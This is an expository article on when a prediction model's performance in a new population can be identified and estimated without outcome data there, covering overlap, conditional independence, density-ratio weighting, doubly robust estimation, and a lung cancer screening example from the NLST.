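# When a predictive model's performance in a new domain can be known without outcome data from that domain

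## The question, the data and the two conditions

A predictive model uses what is known about a case, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking habits, to guess something not yet known, such as whether the patient will develop heart disease. Its makers compare its guesses with recorded outcomes and report the average error. This figure describes the model's error in the place and time the outcomes came from. Other people then want to use the model in another hospital, country or year, where they may have inputs for thousands of cases but no outcomes. Epidemiologists, causal-inference researchers and machine learning researchers have each worked out when the average error in the new setting can be calculated from this kind of data, and their best-known answers give largely the same two conditions.

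Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, give the example of a cardiovascular disease prediction model built on adults in Manchester's hospitals and then considered for patients who visit their family doctor. Those patients' outcomes could take years to arrive, and the doctors would like to know how well the model performs before they start relying on it. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give two other reasons outcome data may be lacking: the outcome may take a specialised assessment to establish, or follow-up may be so incomplete that too few events are recorded. The problem also arises outside medicine, as in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025), which concerns students whose outcomes are partly unobserved.

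A model can perform considerably worse in a new domain. The Computational Barthel Index Tool, built on data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, predicts who will come to depend on others for everyday activities. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* reports that when researchers applied the tool unchanged to a large nursing home cohort, it was worse at distinguishing people who would become dependent from those who would not than it had been among veterans. Some versions did only modestly better than chance at the longer time horizons. The researchers could detect the drop because they had outcome data for the nursing home residents. Such tests tend to be done where outcome data are already available. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, most external validation studies use data that are convenient or easy to collect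 locally, so they often cover only one particular setting.

### The data and the quantity wanted

X denotes the covariates, meaning everything the analyst knows about a case beforehand, and Y denotes the outcome. The source domain, with distribution P, is the population or setting with records of both. The target domain, with distribution Q, is the setting where someone will use the model. The analyst has pairs (X, Y) from P but only X from Q. A domain indicator S equals 1 for source cases and 0 for target cases, so in the combined data Y is missing whenever S = 0.

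The analyst wants to know a target average, E_Q[h(X, Y)], for a chosen function h. If h(X, Y) = Y, this is the mean outcome, such as the share of a family doctor's patients who will develop the disease. If h(X, Y) = L(Y, g(X)), where g is the model and L is a loss (a numerical penalty for error), it is the target risk. The loss can be squared error, absolute error or the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a predicted probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1. Knowing such averages also gives their ratios, such as the proportion of true cases that the model flags.

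The source risk can be a poor estimate of the target risk even when the relation between X and Y is the same in both. Steingrimsson and colleagues simulated a single covariate spread evenly between 0 and 10, with outcomes scattered around the curve 1 + X + 0.5X² and the scatter widening as X grows. A case with X near 0 had about an 82 percent chance of belonging to the source, and a case with X near 10 about an 18 percent chance. Over 10,000 runs, a quadratic regression, which matches the true curve, had an average squared error of 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target. The error was higher in the target because more of its cases had large X, where outcomes are harder to predict. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a covariate with which the average error varies a prediction error modifier.

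They also fitted a straight line, which is the wrong model for these data, and its error rose from 34.5 to 66.3. For both regressions, a weighted average of the source errors, calculated without any target outcomes, equalled the target error on average. So a model's target risk can be computed even if the model is wrong.

### What "identified" means

The target average is identified if the distributions of the available data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Those distributions are P and Q_X, the distribution of the covariates in the target, and the analyst would know both exactly if both samples were infinitely large.

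The working test compares two worlds. Take any two that satisfy the assumptions and agree on all the available data. If they must also agree on the quantity, it is identified, and a single pair that agrees on the data and disagrees on the quantity proves that it is not. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, state this test for questions about causes, and Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give a version for any quantity whatever. In symbols, let D(M) stand for the pair (P, Q_X) in world M and ψ(M) for the target average there. Identification means that

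D(M₁) = D(M₂) implies ψ(M₁) = ψ(M₂)

for every M₁ and M₂ that the assumptions allow.

Basse and Bojinov give the example of a number whose square is 4. The number could be 2 or −2, but if we assume that it is not negative, it must be 2. The assumption rules out −2 without adding any data. Similarly, in the Manchester example, the hospital records and patient lists could be identical whether 5 percent or 15 percent of the family doctors' 60-year-old smokers develop heart disease. The mean outcome is therefore not identified without some assumption about how the domains are related.

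Whether a quantity is identified is a separate question from whether the sample is large enough to estimate it well. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, insisted on this distinction, and Basse and Bojinov describe it as the difference between "what" one can learn from data and "how" to learn it. More data of the same kind does not make an unidentified quantity identifiable, and even an identified quantity may still be estimated poorly from 500 cases, particularly if there are many covariates.

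### Overlap

Overlap requires that every kind of case found in the target also occurs in the source. Formally, any set of covariate values that has probability zero in the source must also have probability zero in the target, which means that Q_X is absolutely continuous with respect to P_X (written Q_X ≪ P_X). In terms of the domain indicator, Pr(S = 1 given X = x) must be above zero for every x that can occur in the target.

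Overlap requires only that the source population cover the target population. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the corresponding condition for treatment effects. A source of adults aged 18 to 90 covers a target aged 65 to 90, and the younger adults in the source don't violate the condition. If the two populations were swapped, overlap would fail because there would be no outcome data for anyone under 65.

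When overlap holds, there is a density ratio w(x) = dQ_X/dP_X, which is how many times as common a covariate value is in the target as in the source. The ratio can be finite everywhere but very large in places, where a few source cases must represent a large part of the target. Some authors therefore require more than overlap. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), for example, assumes that w never exceeds a fixed bound B. Since w averages to 1 over the source, at least a fraction 1/B of the source must lie where w is above zero, which is a tenth if B = 10.

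Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, assumes absolute continuity for X and Y jointly and calls this "a rather strong assumption". If conditional independence also holds, assuming absolute continuity for X alone is equivalent.

### Conditional independence

Conditional independence requires that cases with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes in both domains. In symbols, this is Y ⊥ S given X, or equivalently P(Y given X = x) = Q(Y given X = x) for the values x that occur in the target. Conditional independence and overlap are together enough to identify every target average, because the analyst can learn the average of h(X, Y) at each x from the source data and the frequency of each x from the target data.

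In the Manchester example the condition looks doubtful. A 60-year-old smoker in hospital probably has a different risk from a 60-year-old smoker in a family doctor's waiting room, unless X includes the reason for the hospital stay. Adding covariates to X helps, and they need not be inputs to the model. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that conditional independence may require many more covariates than are worth putting in the model, and that their results adapt easily to this case. But the more finely X describes people, the more likely it is that some combination of covariates in the target never occurs in the source, which would violate overlap.

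The covariates must also mean the same thing in both domains. Webster-Clark and colleagues applied results from a breast cancer trial of 3,871 patients to 46,739 women in a national registry. One covariate was the status of HER2, a receptor protein found on some tumours. It was unknown for 53 percent of the trial patients but only 10 percent of the women in the registry, and the researchers had to merge "negative" with "unknown". The merged category probably covers a different mix of tumours in each dataset, so conditional independence could fail because of record-keeping alone.

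How much of the condition an analyst needs depends on h. For the mean outcome, it is enough that E(Y given X) is the same in both domains. Squared error needs more, because at each x

E[(Y − g(x))²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − g(x))²,

with the mean and variance taken among cases with X = x. Suppose the model predicts 50 for some kind of patient and the true average is 50 in both domains, but individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 5 in the source and 10 in the target. The squared error is 25 in one and 100 in the other. For outcomes coded 0 or 1 the difficulty disappears, since the mean settles the whole distribution. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) adopts the full condition precisely so that it can handle quantities other than the mean.

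### What the data can check

Overlap concerns P_X and Q_X, and the analyst has samples from both, so with unlimited data the analyst could determine whether it holds. Real samples can show this only partly. Twenty yes-or-no covariates make more than a million combinations, and most source samples will miss most of them. A gap in the sample may also arise by chance. If none of 1,000 source patients is over 85, such patients could still make up about 0.3 percent of the source population. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) points out that positivity, the epidemiologists' name for overlap, is a property of populations and does not guarantee adequate overlap in a finite sample.

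Analysts can model the probability that a case with given covariates belongs to the source, and look for target cases where that probability is near zero. They can also check the source study's entry rules. A trial that excluded everyone over 75 has a structural gap, which recruiting more people under the same rules would not fill. Analysts can then either make an extra assumption about the people in the gap or narrow the target population.

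Conditional independence is harder to assess, because it compares the outcomes of source and target cases and the analyst has no target outcomes. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, call the corresponding assumption for treatment effects "strong and untestable" and leave it to be judged from knowledge of the subject matter. Any target outcomes that arrive later can serve as a check. Until then, the analyst must argue for the condition by considering which causes of Y are missing from X and whether those causes differ between the domains.

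### Names for the same conditions

Machine learning researchers define the problem by which distribution changes between domains. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors X changes but the distribution of the outcome Y given X does not. Under label shift, the distribution of Y changes but the distribution of X given Y does not.

A numerical example of a medical test, from *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025), shows the difference. In it, 4.5 percent of people with a negative marker have the disease, as do 30 percent of people with a positive marker. Under covariate shift, those two percentages stay the same in the target population, so the disease rate there is 9.6 percent if 20 percent of people have a positive marker and 19.8 percent if 60 percent do. Under label shift, the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same instead, and the two percentages change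 with the disease rate.

| Field | Overlap | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | Positivity of participation, external positivity | Conditional exchangeability over S |
| Causal graphs | Usually left implicit in the formulas | S-admissibility |
| Machine learning | Shared support; a bounded density ratio is stronger | Covariate shift |
| Survey statistics | Non-zero inclusion probability, no coverage error | Missing at random, ignorable selection |

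The entries match only roughly. Pearl and Bareinboim define S-admissibility for causal effects. A set of covariates is S-admissible if, in a causal diagram, the outcome is independent of the nodes that mark differences between populations, given those covariates and the treatment. Webster-Clark and colleagues use the term more broadly and include positivity as one of its components. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, report another name for the two conditions together, strongly ignorable sample selection.

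In survey statistics, the source is typically a panel of volunteers who answered the question of interest, and the second sample is a properly drawn survey that recorded the covariates but did not include that question. Chrostowski, Chlebicki and Beręsewicz (2025), in *nonprobsvy*, set out the data in the same half-empty table. Here the volunteers belong to the target population, so the comparison is between volunteers and everyone in that population. "Missing at random" is the most misleading of the names, and Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, warn against confusing it with "randomly missing". Volunteers may differ from the population in age or education by any amount, provided that people with the same X are equally likely to volunteer regardless of their Y.

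"Transportability" also has two senses. Ploddi and colleagues use it to mean a model's ability to keep its performance in a separate population. The simulated regression above would fail by that standard because its squared error doubled, even though its target risk was always computable.

### Predictions and treatment effects

Much of the theory was developed for a related problem, using a trial to estimate a treatment's effect in a different population. That problem needs more assumptions because the analyst wants to compare the outcomes the same people would have with and without treatment, and each person can be observed under only one of these. Dahabreh and colleagues list five conditions. Two correspond to overlap and conditional independence. The other three concern the treatment: the outcome observed under a treatment is the one that treatment would produce, treated and untreated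 participants with the same covariates are comparable, and each participant had some chance of receiving each treatment. A well-run randomised trial satisfies those three. Predicting what will happen under ordinary care does not require them.

The treatment problem is easier in another respect, because an effect is a difference and errors common to both arms cancel. Suppose that, among people with the same covariates, 20 percent of untreated and 15 percent of treated patients fall ill in the trial, compared with 30 and 25 percent in the target. Conditional independence fails, but treatment reduces illness by five percentage points in both. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (2026) states both versions of the assumption and notes that equal means imply equal differences. The converse is false, as this example shows, and using the trial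 to predict illness in the target would give rates ten percentage points too low in each arm.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that a difference between populations in who tends to get treated does not prevent an effect from being transported, because randomisation in the trial removes the influence of treatment habits. But the same difference can make a prediction fail. If family doctors prescribe statins to more of their 60-year-old smokers than the hospitals did, fewer of those smokers will develop heart disease, and the distribution of Y given X will have changed unless X includes the prescription.

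## A lung cancer risk model moved from a trial to the US population

The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) compared CT scans with chest X-rays as ways to screen long-term smokers for lung cancer. Participants joined between 2002 and 2004, and researchers followed them until the end of 2009, so the trial's records show who received a diagnosis. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) uses these records to build a model of lung cancer risk. It then estimates the model's average error among all US adults who met the trial's entry criteria, without outcome data from a sample of that population.

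### The trial and the survey

The source data came from 25,825 people in the trial's CT arm, and the outcome was a lung cancer diagnosis within six years. Morrison and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the data from half of these people. Its inputs were age, body mass index, race, education, any earlier cancer, and four facts about smoking: whether the person still smoked, how much, for how many years, and how long ago they had quit. The researchers held out the other half to measure the model's error.

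The researchers drew the target sample from the 2009–2010 round of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which represents US adults living outside institutions. The survey covers each person only once, so it has the covariates but no record of who later developed lung cancer. The researchers selected respondents aged 55 to 74 with no history of lung cancer who had smoked for more than 30 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year) and who still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. This left 189 people with complete data. Defining the target by the trial's entry criteria also protects overlap with the trial population, because it excludes anyone who would have been ineligible for the trial.

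| | Trial | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| Black | 4.4% | 8.2% |
| Did not finish high school | 6.3% | 36.2% |
| College graduate | 31.7% | 11.9% |
| Current smoker | 48.4% | 62.4% |
| Average years of smoking | 39.8 | 42.1 |
| Earlier cancer | 4.1% | 22.3% |

People who had not finished high school were 5.7 times as common in the target population as in the trial, and college graduates were 0.4 times as common. If education were the only difference between the two populations, these would be the density ratios. People with an earlier cancer were 5.4 times as common in the target population. If earlier cancer and education were unrelated in both populations, a trial participant with an earlier cancer and no high school diploma would have a density ratio of about 31 (5.7 × 5.4).

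### Why the two conditions are enough

Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that overlap and conditional independence identify the target risk for any loss function. They do this by rewriting the target risk using only known distributions. In the proof, ℓ(x) is the model's average loss among source cases with X = x.

1. E_Q[L(Y, g(X))] = E_Q[ E_Q[L(Y, g(X)) given X] ]. The overall average equals the average loss for each kind of case, averaged over the kinds. This is true of any distribution.
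2. = E_Q[ E_P[L(Y, g(X)) given X] ] = E_Q[ℓ(X)]. **Conditional independence** allows P to replace Q in the inner average, because cases with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes in both domains and therefore the same average loss. **Overlap** ensures that the inner average exists, since ℓ(x) has no definite value for a kind of case that never occurs in the source.
3. = E_P[w(X) ℓ(X)]. **Overlap** also guarantees that the density ratio w exists, and multiplying by w turns an average over the source into an average over the target.
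4. = E_P[w(X) L(Y, g(X))]. This undoes the first step, this time in the source. Since w(X) is constant among cases with the same X, individual losses can take the place of their average.

The proof expresses the target risk both as the conditional loss averaged over the target, E_Q[ℓ(X)], and as the weighted source loss, E_P[w(X) L(Y, g(X))]. Both formulas involve only P and Q_X, so the target risk is identified.

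Suppose a crude model ignores smoking and predicts a 4 percent chance of lung cancer for everyone, but 2 percent of light smokers and 10.7 percent of heavy smokers actually develop it. The model's average Brier score is then 0.02 for light smokers and 0.10 for heavy smokers. The source population is 80 percent light smokers and 20 percent heavy smokers, while the target population is 50 percent each.

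| | Source share | Target share | Weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 80% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.02 |
| Heavy smokers | 20% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.10 |

The source risk is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. Averaging the conditional losses over the target gives 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06. Weighting the source losses gives 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.10, which is also 0.06.

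### Replacing the density ratio with odds

Counting is enough to find the density ratio when there are two groups, but estimating two densities and dividing one by the other is hard with nine covariates, several of them continuous. Steingrimsson and colleagues instead combine the source and target cases in one file and estimate the odds that a case with given covariates came from the target. This is an ordinary classification problem, so they can use logistic regression or any other method that produces probabilities.

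The odds work because of a short calculation. If the file has n₁ source cases and n₀ target cases, the expected numbers with covariates x are proportional to n₁p(x) and n₀q(x), where p and q are the two densities. The odds of belonging to the target are therefore

o(x) = Pr(S = 0 given x) / Pr(S = 1 given x) = (n₀ / n₁) w(x),

and multiplying them by n₁/n₀ gives the density ratio. The weighted estimate of the target risk is the sum of o(X) × L(Y, g(X)) over the source cases, divided by n₀.

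Suppose the source sample in the smoking example has 800 light and 200 heavy smokers, and the target sample has 50 of each. The odds are 50/800 = 0.0625 for light smokers and 50/200 = 0.25 for heavy smokers. Multiplying by 1,000/100 gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5. If the target sample were five times as large, the odds would be five times as high and the multiplier one-fifth as large, so the weights would stay the same.

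This is why the analyst does not need to know what fraction of each population was sampled. Suppose the trial enrolled an unknown share a of the population its participants represent, and the survey reached a share b of its own. The odds in the file then equal the odds in the combined population multiplied by b/a. This factor is the same for every x, so it disappears when the analyst rescales the weights. The calculation assumes that each sample is random within its population, but NHANES deliberately samples some groups more heavily. It assigns each respondent a survey weight to correct for this, and Morrison and colleagues used those weights both to estimate the odds and to average over the target.

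Sometimes the source is part of the target, as when researchers link a study's participants to a register of everyone of interest. The weight is then 1/Pr(S = 1 given x), because the source cases have to represent the whole population, including themselves.

### What the proof assumes about the model and the covariates

An analyst can compute the target risk even if the model is wrong, because no step in the proof requires g to be right. The true relation between covariates and outcomes must be the same in both domains, but the analyst does not need to know its form.

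In the smoking example, the calculation needs smoking status even though the 4 percent model has no inputs. If the analyst ignored smoking when forming the weights, every weight would be 1 and the calculation would wrongly give the source risk of 0.036. Similarly, a hospital might want a model with five inputs because doctors have to enter them by hand, but still use fifty covariates to work out how well that model would perform.

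Weighting cannot correct for outcomes that vary more in the target. In the earlier example, patients' outcomes averaged 50 in both domains but varied more in the target. The source losses average 25 however the analyst weights the patients, while the target losses average 100. The lung model avoids this problem because its outcome is coded 0 or 1, so the average outcome determines how much outcomes vary.

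### Why source and target risk differ

Smoking is a prediction error modifier here because the average loss is five times as high among heavy smokers. Source and target risk differ when a modifier is distributed differently in the two domains. An analyst can look for this without target outcomes by comparing average losses across groups in the source, then comparing how common those groups are in each domain.

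Race may be such a covariate in lung cancer prediction. HealthDay's *Risk based strategies superior to USPSTF criteria for lung cancer screening* reports that 11 of the 16 lung cancer models compared predicted less than three-quarters of the actual cases among non-Hispanic Black participants. Black people made up 4.4 percent of the NLST participants and 8.2 percent of the eligible survey population, so errors in this group affect overall performance more in the target population.

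A covariate can also modify the error of a perfect model. If the model gave each smoking group its true risk r, the average Brier score in the group would be r(1 − r), or about 0.020 for light smokers and 0.096 for heavy smokers. The overall score would be 0.035 in the source and 0.058 in the target. No model using these covariates could do better in either population, but the outcomes of heavy smokers are harder to predict. A higher Brier score in the target therefore does not by itself mean that the model has missed something about the new population.

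### Weights for fitting and weights for testing

The weights were first used to fit models. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed that if a model has the wrong form, weighting the source cases by the density ratio gives the best large-sample approximation to the outcome distribution in the target. If the model has the right form, the weights only make the fitted model less precise.

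Steingrimsson and colleagues used weights for both purposes in their simulation with the quadratic curve and the straight line. Each run had 1,000 cases, half for fitting and half for testing, and they fitted both models with and without weights.

| Model | True target error | Unweighted source estimate | Weighted source estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, fitted without weights | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
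| Curve, fitted with weights | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Line, fitted without weights | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Line, fitted with weights | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

The weighted estimate is also accurate for the two models fitted with weights. The line fitted with weights has a lower error in the target than the line fitted without them (58.0 against 66.3) but a higher error in the source (43.6 against 34.5), so an analyst who chose between them by ordinary source error would pick the wrong one. Many modelling procedures make hundreds of such choices automatically through cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Steingrimsson and colleagues therefore recommend weighting the errors in cross-validation too.

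### The doubly robust estimator

In practice the analyst has to estimate either ℓ or w, and each can go wrong. The conditional-loss estimator fits a model of the loss given X in the source and averages its predictions over the target cases. The weighting estimator fits a model of which domain a case came from. Morrison and colleagues combine the two:

(1/n₀) { sum over target cases of ℓ̂(X) + sum over source cases of ô(X) [L(Y, g(X)) − ℓ̂(X)] },

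where the hats mark estimates. The first sum is the conditional-loss estimate. The second takes the errors that the loss model made in the source, where the true losses are known, and weights them to show how far off the loss model is in the target.

In large samples this estimator misses the target risk by

E_P[ (ŵ(X) − w(X)) (ℓ(X) − ℓ̂(X)) ].

If either the weights or the loss model is right, one factor is zero everywhere and the estimate is correct. This property is called double robustness. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply. In the smoking example, suppose the analyst estimates the heavy smokers' loss as 0.09 instead of 0.10 and their weight as 2 instead of 2.5, but gets both values right for light smokers. The conditional-loss estimate is then 0.055 and the weighted estimate is 0.05. The doubly robust estimate is 0.055 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.059, which is 0.001 below the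 true value of 0.06.

Because the estimator's error depends on the product of the two auxiliary models' errors, it is also safer to fit those models with flexible machine learning methods. The errors of such methods tend to shrink slowly and may fall like n^(−1/4), while confidence intervals require n^(−1/2). With 10,000 cases, these rates give errors of around 0.1 and 0.01, and the product of two errors of 0.1 is 0.01. The weighting and conditional-loss estimators each depend on only one auxiliary model, so their errors shrink at that model's slower rate.

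Morrison and colleagues tested these estimators in 1,000 simulated datasets with ten covariates and an outcome coded 0 or 1. The unadjusted source estimate was 12 percent too low. Leaving necessary squared terms out of the domain model made the weighting estimate 2.9 percent too low, and leaving them out of the outcome model made the conditional-loss estimate 9.4 percent too low. The doubly robust estimate, which combines the two methods, stayed within 0.2 percent of the truth when only one of the models was wrong. When both were wrong, it was 6.4 percent too low, which is worse than the weighting estimate with the same faulty domain model.

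### Results for the lung model

Morrison and colleagues estimated the lung model's Brier score in the target population in three ways.

| Estimator | Target Brier score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Conditional loss | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three were substantially higher than the score from the trial data alone, so the trial score would have made the model look too good. The estimates are also fairly imprecise. A rough 95 percent interval for the doubly robust estimate is 0.036 to 0.062. The survey included only 189 people. About 800 of the roughly 12,900 trial participants kept for testing had not finished high school, and they had to represent more than a third of the target population.

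The three estimates are close, which is reassuring because they rely on different auxiliary models. But the researchers used simple logistic regressions throughout. Their loss model had the same basic form as the risk model it was used to assess, so if that form was wrong, it was probably wrong in both. All three estimators also assume conditional independence, and would still give similar estimates if that assumption were false.

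The researchers could not compare these figures with the model's true performance in the US population, but they tested the estimators inside the trial. They used a different outcome, whether a participant's first CT scan was positive, and randomly split the participants into an artificial source and target 1,000 times, with a chance of selection that depended only on the covariates. The Brier score calculated from the target's own outcomes was 0.179. The unadjusted source estimate was off by 11 percent, and the three adjusted estimates were each within 1 percent. This way of splitting the participants guaranteed conditional independence, so the test shows that the estimators can correct for differences in real covariates when that condition holds, but not whether it holds between the trial and the US population.

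There is reason to doubt it, because everyone in the source belonged to the CT arm, and CT scans can find cancers that would otherwise come to light later. People with the same covariates but no scans might be less likely to receive a diagnosis within six years. The estimate is therefore best read as the model's error in a population that receives the same screening as the trial participants. Sensitivity analysis can examine how much the estimate would change under a given departure from conditional independence.

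Similar weights can be used to extend the trial's estimate of the effect of screening to the wider population. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* does this with a survey that represents 5.7 million eligible adults, and caps the weights at their 99th percentile. The cap keeps a few unusual participants from dominating the result but adds some bias.

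### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

Doctors often care less about a model's average loss than about whether it separates people who will develop a disease from those who won't. Sensitivity is the share of future cases that the model flags as high risk, and specificity is the share of other people it doesn't flag. Each is a ratio of two averages over the target population, so the same proof applies to its numerator and denominator. To estimate sensitivity, the analyst adds up the weights of the people in the source data who developed the disease and were above the cut-off, then divides by the total weight of everyone in the source data who developed it.

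The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person who develops the disease has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who does not. It concerns pairs of people, so there is no loss for a single case to average. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, show that the same kind of data still identify it. The weighted formula compares every source case that has the disease with every source case that does not, and gives each pair the product of its two weights:

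AUC_Q = E_P[w(X) w(X′) 1{g(X) > g(X′), Y = 1, Y′ = 0}] / E_P[w(X) w(X′) 1{Y = 1, Y′ = 0}].

Here (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) are two independent source cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The target must include both people who develop the disease and people who do not, or the denominator is zero. Multiplying weights makes extreme values more extreme, so a pair of people with weights of 10 each counts 100 times.

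The AUC depends on the mix of people in a population, even when the model and the disease stay the same. For example, a model that only separates light smokers from heavy smokers does better than chance in a mixed population, but among heavy smokers alone it gives everyone the same score and its AUC is 0.5. Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking*, observe that researchers rarely treat the AUC as a property of a particular population, and warn that this can make comparisons between studies misleading.

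*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) calculated all these measures for another lung cancer model. The source data came from people who had received chest X-rays in either the NLST or a second trial, the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial. With several source studies, overlap requires only that each kind of target case occur in at least one of them. The target sample was 219 people from the 2003–2004 round of NHANES, representing about 8.5 million. The covariates now included heart disease, which was present in 28 percent of the target and 12 to 13 percent of the trial participants.

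| Measure | Trials, unadjusted | Target, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| Sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Specificity | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The AUC barely changed, but sensitivity and specificity changed greatly because the researchers kept a cut-off chosen in the NLST. People in the target population had higher predicted risks, so more of them exceeded the cut-off, whether or not they went on to develop cancer. The published figures imply that the model flags about 34 percent of the trial participants and 61 percent of the target population. A screening programme that planned its capacity from the trial figure would have too few scanners. The programme could calculate the flagged share in the target population without outcome data or assumptions about outcomes, because that share depends only on the covariates.

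The same figures imply that about 5.4 percent of the trial participants and 8 percent of the target population develop lung cancer within six years. Predicting each population's average risk for everyone in it would give Brier scores of about 0.051 and 0.074, so most of the increase in the table is probably because lung cancer is more common in the target population. The model scores slightly worse than this rule in both populations even though it ranks people better than chance, which suggests that its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

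Later work deals with errors in the estimated density ratio and risk score. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) cautions that weighted estimates of these measures can be poor when the density ratio model is badly estimated. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) adds a correction for errors in an estimated risk score near the cut-off, where a small error can move a person across the cut-off and switch that person's contribution between 0 and 1.

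### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives each new case a set of possible outcomes instead of a single guess. The set is meant to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The analyst scores each case in a held-back part of the source data by how badly the true outcome fits the model's prediction, then finds the cut-off that about 90 percent of the scores do not exceed. The set for a new case contains every outcome whose score would not exceed that cut-off.

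Coverage, the probability that the set contains the true outcome, is another average to which the proof applies, with h(X, Y) equal to 1 when Y is in the set and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sets contain the true outcome for 95 percent of light smokers and 70 percent of heavy smokers. Coverage is then 90 percent in the source from the earlier example, but only 82.5 percent in the half-and-half target. To correct this, the weighted method counts each source score in proportion to its weight when finding the cut-off. It also reserves some weight for the new case, so a person of a type that is rare in the source may receive a set containing every possible outcome.

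The guarantee holds exactly only if the weights are known, and in practice the analyst must estimate them. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested the method on models moved between US intensive care units. For predicting death, ordinary conformal sets fell short of 90 percent coverage in 63 percent of the evaluations, compared with 5 percent for weighted sets. On a harder task, identifying which of eight conditions a patient had, weighting reduced the failure rate from 78 to 27 percent. They suggest that the remaining failures may reflect small datasets or changes in how outcomes depend on covariates.

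The improvement made the prediction sets less useful. For predicting death, the average weighted set contained 1.64 of the two possible answers, up from 1.31, so at least 64 percent of the sets must have included both "dies" and "survives". The hospitals differed so much that a classifier could usually identify which one a patient came from, with an average AUC of 0.94, leaving few source patients who resemble those in the target. Coverage is also an average over the target population, so a method can reach 90 percent overall and still fall short for a particular group. When Tuwani and Beam divided the patients into six ethnic groups, the weighted sets for predicting death reached the intended coverage in five, compared with one for the ordinary sets.

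## People the trial never enrolled: when overlap fails

The National Lung Screening Trial enrolled people aged 55 to 74 with at least 30 pack-years of smoking. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening people aged 50 to 80 with at least 20 pack-years. A clinic that follows this guidance will screen 52-year-olds, 78-year-olds and people with 25 pack-years, and the trial has no outcomes for any of them. Morrison and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting their target population to people who met the trial's entry criteria, but the clinic can't choose its patients that way.

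A covariate value is covered if cases like it occur in the source population, and uncovered otherwise. Age 52 is uncovered here because the trial population has no 52-year-olds. In one possible world, 1 percent of 52-year-old smokers develop lung cancer within six years, and in another, 10 percent do. The risk for anyone the trial could have enrolled is the same in both worlds, and so are the trial's records and the clinic's patient list. Conditional independence also holds in both, because the trial population has no 52-year-olds whose risk could differ from that of the clinic's 52-year-olds. The clinic's average risk is therefore not identified.

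### How much an uncovered group matters

Let m be the share of the target population with uncovered covariates. The target mean splits into two parts:

E_Q[Y] = (1 − m) E_Q[Y given X covered] + m E_Q[Y given X uncovered].

If conditional independence holds, the source data identify μ, the average of Y among covered cases. If Y lies between 0 and 1, its average among uncovered cases can be anything from 0 to 1. The target mean therefore lies between (1 − m)μ and (1 − m)μ + m, an interval of width m. With m = 0.2 and μ = 0.03, the interval runs from 0.024 to 0.224. The clinic's true m is probably larger, since the guidance adds younger people, older people and lighter smokers.

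Every value in the interval is possible, because some level of risk among the patients the trial did not cover would produce it. No statistical method can narrow the interval without another assumption.

The target risk has a similar bound. If a model predicts a probability g for an uncovered patient, that patient's Brier score is (1 − g)² if the disease develops and g² if it does not. These differ by |1 − 2g|, so the interval for the target risk has width m times the average of |1 − 2g| among uncovered patients. The width is 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.184 if the model predicts 4 percent for all of them, and zero if it predicts 50 percent, because the score is then 0.25 whether or not the disease develops. The target risk can therefore be identified even when the target mean is not, but only if the model gives every uncovered patient a useless prediction of 50 percent.

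An interval can still be enough for a decision. If 5 percent of patients are uncovered and μ is 0.03, the target mean is at most 0.0785. A clinic that can handle a rate of 10 percent needs no further information.

### Narrowing the target, extrapolating and limiting the slope

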